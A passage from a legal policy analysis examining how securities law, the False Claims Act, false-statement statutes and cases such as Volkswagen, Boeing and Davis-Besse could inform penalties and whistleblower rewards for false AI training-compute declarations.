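Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders needed human help. For a time, it also failed to disclose that the speech recognition technology belonged to another company. In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no penalty, citing the company's cooperation, corrective steps and financial condition. The SEC charged no executives. It relied mainly on a provision that covers negligent statements in the sale of securities, along with Presto's reporting duties.

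Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, faces much heavier sanctions. Federal prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on the app, when the true automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines processed the orders by hand. In April 2025 they charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC sued him the same day, seeking a penalty, repayment of his gains and a bar on serving as an officer or director. The allegations have not been proven.

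The penalties in the settled cases were small. At $2 per chip-hour, Delphia's $225,000 penalty would rent the 20,000 chips in the earlier example for less than six hours. The Nate case is a better warning to executives because prosecutors charged the person who allegedly lied. It also shows that securities law applies to unlisted companies, since Nate raised its money privately.

### A jury for developers accused of lying

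The SEC could once choose whether to seek a fine for fraud in federal court or before its own administrative law judges. It brought an in-house case against the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm and fined them $300,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that anyone the SEC wants to fine for securities fraud has a right under the Seventh Amendment to have a jury decide the case. The Court reasoned that the SEC's anti-fraud rules replicate the traditional legal claim of fraud, which juries have long decided, and that the fines are meant to punish.

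The ruling covers penalties under the general anti-fraud provision for securities sales, the anti-fraud provision for investment advisers, and the statute behind Rule 10b-5, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Strips SEC of Ability To Seek Civil Penalties* (2024). The SEC can still settle cases like Delphia's without a jury, because a company can waive its right to a trial.

A federal AI agency that wanted to fine developers in-house would face the same objection, because a charge that a developer knowingly declared a false compute figure looks much like fraud. *Separation of Powers*, a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, explains that the Court treated the substance of a claim as more important than the label Congress gives it. Congress therefore couldn't avoid a jury by renaming fraud a "declaration violation".

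The agency would have a better chance of imposing fines in-house for late filing or for exceeding a compute limit. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to do this for breaches of workplace safety rules, and in *Jarkesy* it distinguished that case instead of overruling it. Training limits are also technical safety rules, and they have no obvious equivalent in traditional fraud law. But *Atlas Roofing* may not last. Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication* suggests that the majority seemed to abandon the precedent even while distinguishing it. A fine for a careless mistake in a declaration falls between the two cases, so it is hard to predict whether courts would allow it.

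Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by having the agency sue for fines in federal court. But a 117-day training run could finish long before a trial began, so the agency would also need the power to suspend an exemption immediately. *Jarkesy* concerned civil penalties, and a suspension is not a fine, although a developer could still challenge one in court.

The Seventh Amendment's right to a civil jury doesn't bind the states, so *Jarkesy* wouldn't prevent New York's new AI office from imposing its $1,000-a-day penalty for an uncorrected false disclosure statement. A developer might still invoke the right to a jury in the state constitution.

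### Lies that investors never see

Suppose a developer files a confidential declaration of 8 × 10^25 operations, uses 1.1 × 10^26 and tells investors nothing about the run. The declaration is false, but no investor relied on it, and the SEC would struggle to show that the developer made it in connection with a securities transaction. *Macquarie* would also block an investor from suing under Rule 10b-5(b) over the developer's silence alone.

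The same lie could become securities fraud if the developer later told investors that it "complies with all limits on AI training". A moratorium could make securities liability more likely by requiring every developer with outside investors to state publicly each year whether its declarations were accurate. The compute figures could stay confidential. An executive who signed the annual statement knowing about the overrun would risk the criminal and civil sanctions for securities fraud as well as those in the declaration law.

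This would not help with a laboratory that belongs to a government or a single wealthy owner, because it may have no investors to deceive. Securities law also measures harm by what investors lose. If an illegal training run produced a dangerous model, people could not sue privately under Rule 10b-5 unless they had bought or sold the company's securities. A declaration law would have to base its penalties on the danger the lie concealed, even if the developer's shareholders made money from the lie.

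## What could the False Claims Act model add?

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly lie to the US government to get public money, and it rewards insiders who expose them. An offender can owe three times what the government lost, and an insider who sues on the government's behalf typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The act would not cover most training declarations, because a developer that files one isn't asking for money. But a declaration law could copy the rewards to give an engineer who knows about a hidden training run a reason to report it.

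### What counts as a false claim

Congress passed the act during the Civil War to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. A claim is a request for government money or property, such as an invoice to a federal agency. It can be false even if the supplier delivered what it promised at the right price.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be false if it describes the services but omits that the provider broke a legal requirement, which makes the description a misleading half-truth.

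The requirement must also be material to the government's decision to pay, a standard the Court called "demanding". A contract that makes the requirement a condition of payment helps the government show this, but isn't enough. If officials paid a claim in full while knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An AI authority that ignored wrong compute figures for years would therefore weaken its case against the next developer.

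The offender must have acted knowingly. The statute's definition, reproduced in Post & Schell's *31 USC 3729*, covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no specific intent to defraud. An executive acts in deliberate ignorance if she avoids the engineers so that she can sign an invoice without learning about an overrun.

In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the liability of a company accused of exploiting an unclear rule depends on what the company knew and believed when it made its claims. Whistleblowers had accused the supermarket chain SuperValu of reporting its pharmacies' full retail prices to government health programmes when many customers paid a discounted price. The decision reversed a lower court, which had ruled for SuperValu because its reading of the pricing rule was objectively reasonable, whether or not anyone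 at the company believed it at the time.

This would help an authority with the dispute over fine-tuning. Suppose a rule on training compute doesn't mention fine-tuning, and a developer's staff believe fine-tuning counts but leave it out of the declaration. The developer could not escape liability even if its lawyers later found a plausible contrary reading. A developer that honestly misread the rule would not have made a knowingly false declaration, whereas California's SB 53 protects an honest belief only if it was also reasonable.

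### What a developer would owe

Under the False Claims Act, the government can collect three times its damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) puts the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. The range has not risen in 2026, because the government had no inflation data for October 2025, according to PRIA's *Railroad Board Freezes Penalties After Losing Inflation Data*.

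Suppose a federal research programme pays for the chips in the earlier 117-day training run, on condition that total compute, including fine-tuning, stays under 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips cost about $112 million. The developer sends four invoices, each confirming that it is meeting the condition, although it has planned all along to exceed the limit. If a court finds that the government would have paid nothing had it known this, triple damages come to about $337 million. Penalties for the four invoices add at most $114,476.

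The court might instead find that the research was worth everything the government paid for it. Damages could then be zero, leaving only the penalties, which would cover less than three hours of renting the same chips. Penalties per claim matter much more in health care, where a company may send thousands of bills. For 10,000 false bills, even the minimum penalties would total $143 million.

A company can reduce its liability under the False Claims Act by reporting a violation early. According to the statute's text on GovInfo, a court may award as little as double damages, instead of triple, if the company gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun. A declaration law could offer a similar reduction to a developer that discovers an overrun and reports it promptly.

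### How an insider brings a case

In a qui tam action, a private person sues on the government's behalf. Judge Willett (2026) describes the procedure in a decision for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the public and the accused company cannot see it. The government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, though a court can extend that deadline. If the government declines, the whistleblower can continue alone, but the government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the case.

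The whistleblower generally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. If a court awarded the full $337 million in triple damages in the research example, a 15% share would be about $51 million.

In fiscal year 2025, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion, a record. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, and qui tam (whistleblower) cases accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the total, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government may never collect some of this money, since The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen.

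### Contractors that misreported their cybersecurity

The False Claims Act cases most like a false training declaration involve cybersecurity. Many US defence contracts require companies to follow a list of security controls called NIST SP 800-171. Contractors assess themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and send the score to the Defense Department. Like a compute total, the score is a technical figure that the company calculates and the government often can't check independently.

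In January 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

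Even if the first score was an honest mistake, MORSECORP left it uncorrected for 11 months after learning it was wrong. A contractor in that position risks making a new false claim with every invoice. A developer usually sends no invoices after filing a training declaration, so the act would not put the same pressure on it to correct an error.

In the Georgia Tech case, the government claimed that the university and its research corporation reported a campus-wide cybersecurity score of 98 in December 2020, although the campus had no single IT system and the score was based on a "fictitious" environment. One laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research also allegedly ran without antivirus software until December 2021. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team sued. The research corporation settled for $875,000 without any court finding it liable, and the two received $201,250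 of that, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

Illumina allegedly sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies while falsely claiming that their software met recognised security standards. A former director at the company sued. Illumina settled for $9.8 million without a finding of liability, and she received $1.9 million (the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had breached the machines' security, according to Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc*. An AI authority would want the same rule so that it could punish a false declaration before the model harmed anyone.

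Government audits can also expose a false score. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024, and the company settled for $507,144.

But insiders have started most of these cases. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements under a Justice Department initiative on cybersecurity fraud that began in 2021, 11 of them from whistleblower suits. The largest, with the spacesuit maker ILC Dover and a related company in November 2026, was for $13 million. Half of that was restitution, which means the companies paid double damages instead of triple. Their former director of security, who said he sued after they ignored his warnings,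 received $2.35 million.

A frontier developer could rent 20,000 chips for less than two weeks with $13 million. The sums in these cases were much smaller than in health care because the act bases damages on what the government lost, and a contractor with poor security may still have delivered useful work.

### When the act could apply to AI training

A developer that understates its compute to keep a moratorium exemption is not claiming public money by doing so, but the False Claims Act could still apply if money changed hands for another reason.

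The most likely case is one in which a developer sells a model to federal agencies under a contract that requires the developer to have followed all limits on training. If the developer had hidden 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning that took it over a limit, its invoices could be false claims. The Illumina settlement supports this approach, because the government's complaint was partly about how the company had developed its software. Under *Escobar*, though, the agencies would have to show that the training limit mattered to their decision to pay. That would be hard to show if they kept buying the model after learning about the overrun.

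Subsidised compute is similar, because a developer that lies to obtain chips or research funds from the government has made a claim for public property or money.

The act also covers false statements that reduce what a company owes the government. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) describes a case in which false customs declarations allegedly led importers to pay too little duty. A federal AI authority could create the same liability by charging a fee based on training compute. If the fee were $1 million per 10^25 operations, a developer that hid 3 × 10^25 operations would avoid $3 million in fees but risk $9 million in triple damages, plus penalties.

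A fine that a developer avoids by not being caught would probably not count as money it owed. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit considered a claim that the chemical company DuPont had avoided penalties by failing to report gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. The court held that a penalty the government might have imposed but hadn't was not an obligation to pay. Most lies to regulators therefore fall outside the act.

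A declaration law would have to make the false declaration itself the offence. It would also need a different basis for the penalty, because the False Claims Act triples the government's loss, which here would be zero. One option is to triple the cost of the undeclared compute. The 44 days of hidden fine-tuning cost about $42 million, so the penalty would be about $127 million, and a whistleblower's share would be between $19 million and $38 million.

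Congress has previously allowed qui tam suits where no public money was at stake, and they were abused. Patent law once let anyone sue a company that marked its products with a false patent number to deceive the public, and keep half of a fine of up to $500. After an appeals court ruled in 2009 that the fine applied to each article sold, opportunists filed hundreds of suits, often over patents that had merely expired. One sued over more than 21 billion disposable cup lids, which could have brought a fine of more than $10 trillion. He lost because the manufacturer had not intended to deceive anyone. In 2011 Congress ended private suits by people who had not been harmed. A declaration law would avoid much of this if it defined what counts as one violation and paid only people who supply information the authority doesn't already have.

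### Rewards and protection in other laws

The SEC also pays whistleblowers, but they give their information to the agency instead of suing. If the information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, they receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. They can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer.

An engineer could claim an SEC reward for exposing a hidden training run only if the developer had also broken securities law. A developer that lied in its declarations would be more likely to have broken that law if it had to tell investors each year whether the declarations were accurate.

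AI laws and bills have so far focused on protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who only reserves chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

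The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors across the industry who report AI security vulnerabilities, dangers or violations of federal law, and would stop companies from making them sign these rights away. It doesn't appear to have passed.

| | Reward | Remedies for retaliation | Who brings the case against the company |
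|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | Job back, double back pay, damages | Government or whistleblower |
| SEC programme | 10–30% of the money collected | Job back, double back pay | SEC |
| SB 53 | None | Court orders and legal costs | California Attorney General |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | None | Job back, double back pay, damages | No new enforcer |

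Protection alone may not persuade a well-paid engineer to come forward. Suppose she holds $20 million of her employer's shares, which would fall by a quarter if the public learned of the illegal run. She would lose $5 million, and selling before she reported it would probably be insider trading. If SB 53 paid her 15% of its maximum penalty, she would get $150,000. A 15% share of a $127 million penalty would be $19 million, enough to cover the loss and several years without work.

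She would still need protection from retaliation, because a reward might come years later or not at all. ILC's former security director claimed he lost his job for raising his concerns, and the company appears to have paid another $180,000 to settle that claim.

### Do rewards expose more fraud?

The act's history suggests rewards encourage whistleblowers to sue. The original act gave them half the recovery. In 1943, Congress removed the guaranteed payment and restricted whistleblower suits, which then nearly disappeared, according to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*. The suits revived after Congress restored substantial rewards in 1986. However, Congress changed other rules at the same time, including who could sue and how much the offender owed. More suits also don't necessarily mean the government is detecting a larger share of the fraud.

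Dyck, Morse and Zingales offer better evidence in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), which examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where qui tam rewards are available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Part of the gap may exist because medical billing fraud is easier for staff to notice, but the gap is large enough that the rewards probably matter too.

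Whistleblower rewards should work fairly well for detecting hidden training. Employees have to schedule the chips, prepare the data and watch the run, so several of them would have direct evidence. Rewards would help less if a developer falsely told its engineers that the authority had approved the fine-tuning, since they would not know there was anything to report. The authority could reduce this problem by letting staff on a training run see the developer's declaration.

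Rewards can also delay reports. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower's reward grows as the company sends more false invoices, which gives an insider a reason to wait. An authority would much rather hear about an illegal training run early than after the model exists, so it could offer the largest rewards to people who report before a run finishes.

### Weak suits and leaked secrets

Many qui tam suits fail. According to Mondaq's figures for January 2009 to June 2020, the government took over only about 25% of them. Roughly 90% of those ended in a settlement, compared with around 10% of the rest, so about 30% of all suits settled. An AI developer might have to spend years answering an accusation from an employee who misunderstood how to count compute.

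The government can stop weak cases. Willett's decision upheld the dismissal of a suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials after the government argued that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. This power also makes qui tam suits less useful when the government wants to shield a favoured AI laboratory. A case isn't necessarily weak because the government declined to join it, since whistleblowers won the Janssen judgment without the government's help.

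Developers would also worry about trade secrets, because a complaint about a training run might describe the model's design or data. The complaint would be sealed at first, but courts normally unseal complaints once the government has decided whether to join the case. Federal trade secrets law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A confidential tip to the authority is a safer way to report information about how to build a dangerous model than a lawsuit that will eventually become public.

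### The constitutional challenge

Some defendants argue that Congress cannot let private people enforce the government's claims. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused Florida Medical Associates of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The government declined to join the case, and she pursued it alone for five more years. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed it, ruling that she was exercising the powers of a federal officer without a constitutional appointment.

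On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling. It held that a whistleblower isn't an officer because the role is temporary and personal, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026). Each case eventually ends, and the whistleblower is paid at most once. The court left the trial judge to decide whether the suits unlawfully take executive power from the president. The defendants have until 30 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Holland & Knight, 2026).

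Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that three Supreme Court justices have suggested that the arguments against qui tam suits are substantial, but that the Court declined to take up the question in May 2026. Whistleblowers can keep suing for now, though cases that the government hasn't joined may be the most vulnerable. At the Third Circuit argument in the Janssen case, one judge asked why the challengers were attacking the whole system instead of only those suits, according to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*.

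A declaration law could avoid this dispute by following the SEC programme, offering insiders large rewards but letting only the authority sue. That would also keep weak cases out of court and protect secrets better. But the authority could ignore a good tip because of overwork or political pressure. Congress could require it to answer each credible tip within 30 days and send unresolved ones to an independent inspector general. That would be quick enough to catch the 44-day fine-tuning run before it finished.

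## What happened when firms falsified technical reports to regulators?

A developer that understates its training compute is much like a carmaker that falsifies its emissions data, because each holds the technical evidence and the regulator relies on its report. Volkswagen agreed to pay the US government $4.3 billion in penalties for rigging emissions tests, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for deceiving the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, and later agreed to pay the same amount again. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, and a jury acquitted him. In both cases the regulator approved the product on false information and learned the truth only later, after years of sales in Volkswagen's case and a fatal crash in Boeing's.

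### The general crime of false statements

Unlike the False Claims Act, section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies even when no public money is at stake. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* lists five things prosecutors must prove: the defendant made a statement or used a document, it was false, it was material, the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully, and the matter fell within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum prison term is five years, or eight if the offence involves terrorism, according to the U.S. Code. Fines can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is higher.

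The crime covers spoken and unsworn statements, including ones that no law required. A statement can be material even if officials did not believe it or never read it, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that no official read its declaration. The crime can also cover statements made to private companies. Courts have applied the section to falsified test reports that a supplier gave to a company building a nuclear plant under federal regulation. By the same reasoning, a developer that lied to an outside assessor working under a federal AI law might be guilty.

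Omissions are harder to prosecute, because the government must show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact. A question on a government form can create that duty, so if a form asks about planned fine-tuning, a developer that conceals it may be committing a crime.

A developer might also argue that its answer was literally true, a defence courts accept only when the answer is undisputedly true. Suppose a form asked for "training compute", the developer answered only that "pre-training will use 8 × 10^25 operations", and pre-training used that amount. The answer would be true on one reading of the question and false on another, and a jury could decide which reading the developer had in mind.

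Carelessness is not enough for a conviction. In the U.S. Department of Justice's view, a defendant acts wilfully only if they know in general terms that their conduct is unlawful, though some appeals courts require only that they knew the statement was false. Several courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. A developer that thinks an authority has no right to ask for its compute figures can refuse to answer or challenge the rule in court, but the Supreme Court has held that it cannot lie and then contest the authority's right to ask.

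### Rules for water and nuclear power

The Clean Water Act makes false reporting a separate offence because plants that discharge waste water measure and report their own pollution. Knowingly making a false statement or tampering with monitoring can bring up to two years in prison or a $10,000 fine, with higher penalties for repeat offenders, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1319*. The act's definition of a "person" includes responsible corporate officers.

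The tampering offence would be useful for AI because a developer could alter the software that counts its chips' operations and then accurately report the count it produces. If the law punished only false statements, the developer's lawyers could argue that the report was not false. A ban on tampering with the software would remove that defence.

Certifying a false report can be an offence in itself. In *United States v. Kuhn* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2001), prosecutors charged a man with causing false statements on one day and with certifying a false discharge report the next. Prosecutors can also charge such conduct under section 1001, which carries a longer maximum sentence. ELR's *United States v. White* (2001) summarises a case in which two people were convicted under that section over falsified measurements of water cloudiness in reports to a state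 water district.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires accuracy whatever the licensee's state of mind. Its *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires information from licensees to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An honest but careless answer can break this rule, although it would not be a crime under section 1001. The Atomic Energy Act also allows the NRC to revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application.

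The same regulation also requires a licensee to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety. A licensee breaks this duty only if it has identified the information as significant and does not report it, which gives it a reason to avoid examining information closely. A training declaration law could avoid this by counting the deadline from when the developer's records first show an overrun, whether or not anyone has identified it as significant.

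### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio resembles a false training declaration even more closely than the Volkswagen or Boeing cases, because the plant's owner was asking to keep the plant running. In August 2001, after cracks were found in the nozzles on top of the reactor at a similar plant, the NRC asked operators to describe their recent inspections and anything that had obstructed them. It wanted high-risk plants to shut down for a full inspection by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in April 2002.

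The plant's past inspections had been poor because deposits of boric acid, which can be a sign of leaks, had blocked the camera. An engineer's first draft of the company's reply to the NRC nonetheless claimed that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected, according to the appeals court opinion that the NRC (2010) attached to a filing. The engineer changed the figure to a "majority" after a colleague questioned it, and when the contractor compiling the reply asked what that meant, he said 90%. The NRC relied on the company's letters when it let the plant run until February 2002. The delayed inspection found five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football, where acid had eaten into the steel of the reactor's lid.

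The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, admitted that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC, according to Corporate Crime Reporter. It paid $28 million in 2006 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company complies. David Geisen, an engineering manager, was convicted on three counts under section 1001. One count involved photo captions that he wrote to suggest the inspections had worked. The captions left out what prosecutors called "mountains" of boric acid.

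Geisen faced up to five years in prison on each count. The judge gave him four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). An engineer deciding whether to sign a false declaration might reasonably give more weight to the sentence Geisen received than to the statutory maximum.

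Two tribunals also disagreed about what Geisen knew. The trial judge told the jury that deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in July 2010. An NRC licensing board reviewed the agency's separate order banning him from nuclear work and found in 2009 that the agency's staff had not proved he actually knew the answers were false.

### How Volkswagen cheated

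In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market. They realised they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and still make a car that enough people would buy. So they wrote software to cheat the emissions test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model year 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. It assured regulators that the cars complied with the law. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software recognised this pattern, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratory readings were genuine but did not show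 how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

Volkswagen passed up several chances to stop. In 2012 some cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the cleaner test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers improved the cheat by having the car check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars and told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

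Outsiders exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars with portable equipment. The university's results, published in March 2014, showed far higher emissions than the laboratory tests. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen's staff blamed technical problems for over 18 months before the company admitted the cheating in September 2015.

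An AI authority could copy this method by checking declarations against something other than the developer's own count of operations, such as a data centre's electricity use. It should not announce exactly what it will check, since Volkswagen's software worked only because the test pattern was public.

### What Volkswagen and its managers paid

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. Its penalties totaled $4.3 billion, made up of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor.

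The fine could have been much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* put the losses Volkswagen caused at about $8.5 billion, after halving the estimate because either side might have lost in court. The sentencing guidelines multiplied that figure by two to four, giving a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. Prosecutors reduced the bottom of the range by about 20% for cooperation, then subtracted $11 billion that Volkswagen was already paying to compensate customers and repair environmental damage. That left roughly $2.7 billion, close to the final fine. A similar calculation would be difficult for a hidden training run, which has no customers with a measurable loss.

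Two Volkswagen employees pleaded guilty in US courts and were sentenced to prison. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months and a $200,000 fine in August 2017. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environment and engineering office in Michigan, received seven years and a $400,000 fine that December. The FBI had arrested Schmidt in Miami while he was visiting the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* records that most of the others whom US prosecutors charged, including the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, stayed in Germany. Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

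German courts moved more slowly. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, the former head of diesel development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). A former department head received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that the most senior defendant, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board, received the lightest sentence, a suspended term of one year and three months.

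These verdicts are not final, because the defendants have appealed. Another trial has since opened in Braunschweig, with six defendants and more than 150 hearing dates scheduled up to December 2028. The news agency dpa-AFX, in *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, also reports more than 30 separate proceedings against people accused of giving false testimony during the earlier hearings.

The most senior person punished so far is Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. In 2023 he received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that the verdict is final. iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate* reports that the court found he must have realised by July 2016 that emissions might have been manipulated, yet let sales continue until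 early 2018. The court did not find that he had planned the cheating. For AI, the equivalent would be an executive who learns after filing that a declaration was probably wrong and lets the training continue.

Winterkorn has not faced a full trial. Prosecutors alleged that he knew about the illegal software by May 2014, which he denies. The German court has suspended his case because of his ill health.

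### What Boeing withheld

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down automatically. A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much training pilots would need to switch from the older 737. Boeing wanted the group to require only a short computer course, because airlines would have to pay for simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

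Boeing had told this group that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. During development, engineers extended it to much lower speeds, such as those just after take-off. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, noticed the change in a simulator in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct Boeing's account, and two months later he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report. The FAA published the report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, and required only the computer course.

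In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA's training specialists learned only after the crash that the software could operate at low speeds. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

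Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the change to MCAS. Those officials were checking whether the aircraft was safe to fly. One part of the agency therefore knew about the change while another relied on outdated information. An authority for AI training could reduce this risk by keeping each run's declaration in a single file and requiring the developer to correct that file, so that telling one official would not count as disclosure.

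### How the Boeing cases ended

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the case for three years under a settlement of just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion compensated airlines, $500 million went to the families of those who died, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but the agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

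That October, prosecutors indicted Forkner for defrauding Boeing's airline customers and for fraud involving aircraft parts, but not under section 1001. The judge dismissed the parts charges before trial. Forkner's lawyers argued that engineers had never told him MCAS had been extended, that his message described a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts after less than two hours. Because those counts concerned fraud on airlines, the verdict did not settle whether he had knowingly misled the FAA.

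In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government planned to choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the government agreed to drop the charge, and Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty, add $444.5 million to a fund for the families and spend $455 million on safety and compliance.

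Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, which left Boeing without a criminal conviction for the deception it had admitted in 2021. He wrote that he didn't think the dismissal served the public interest but that the law gave him little power to refuse it. Families of the victims challenged the decision.

### The two cases compared

| | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| How the regulator found out | Road tests by outside researchers, then 18 months of questions | A fatal crash |
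| From the deception to the first corporate criminal settlement | More than eight years | Just over four years |
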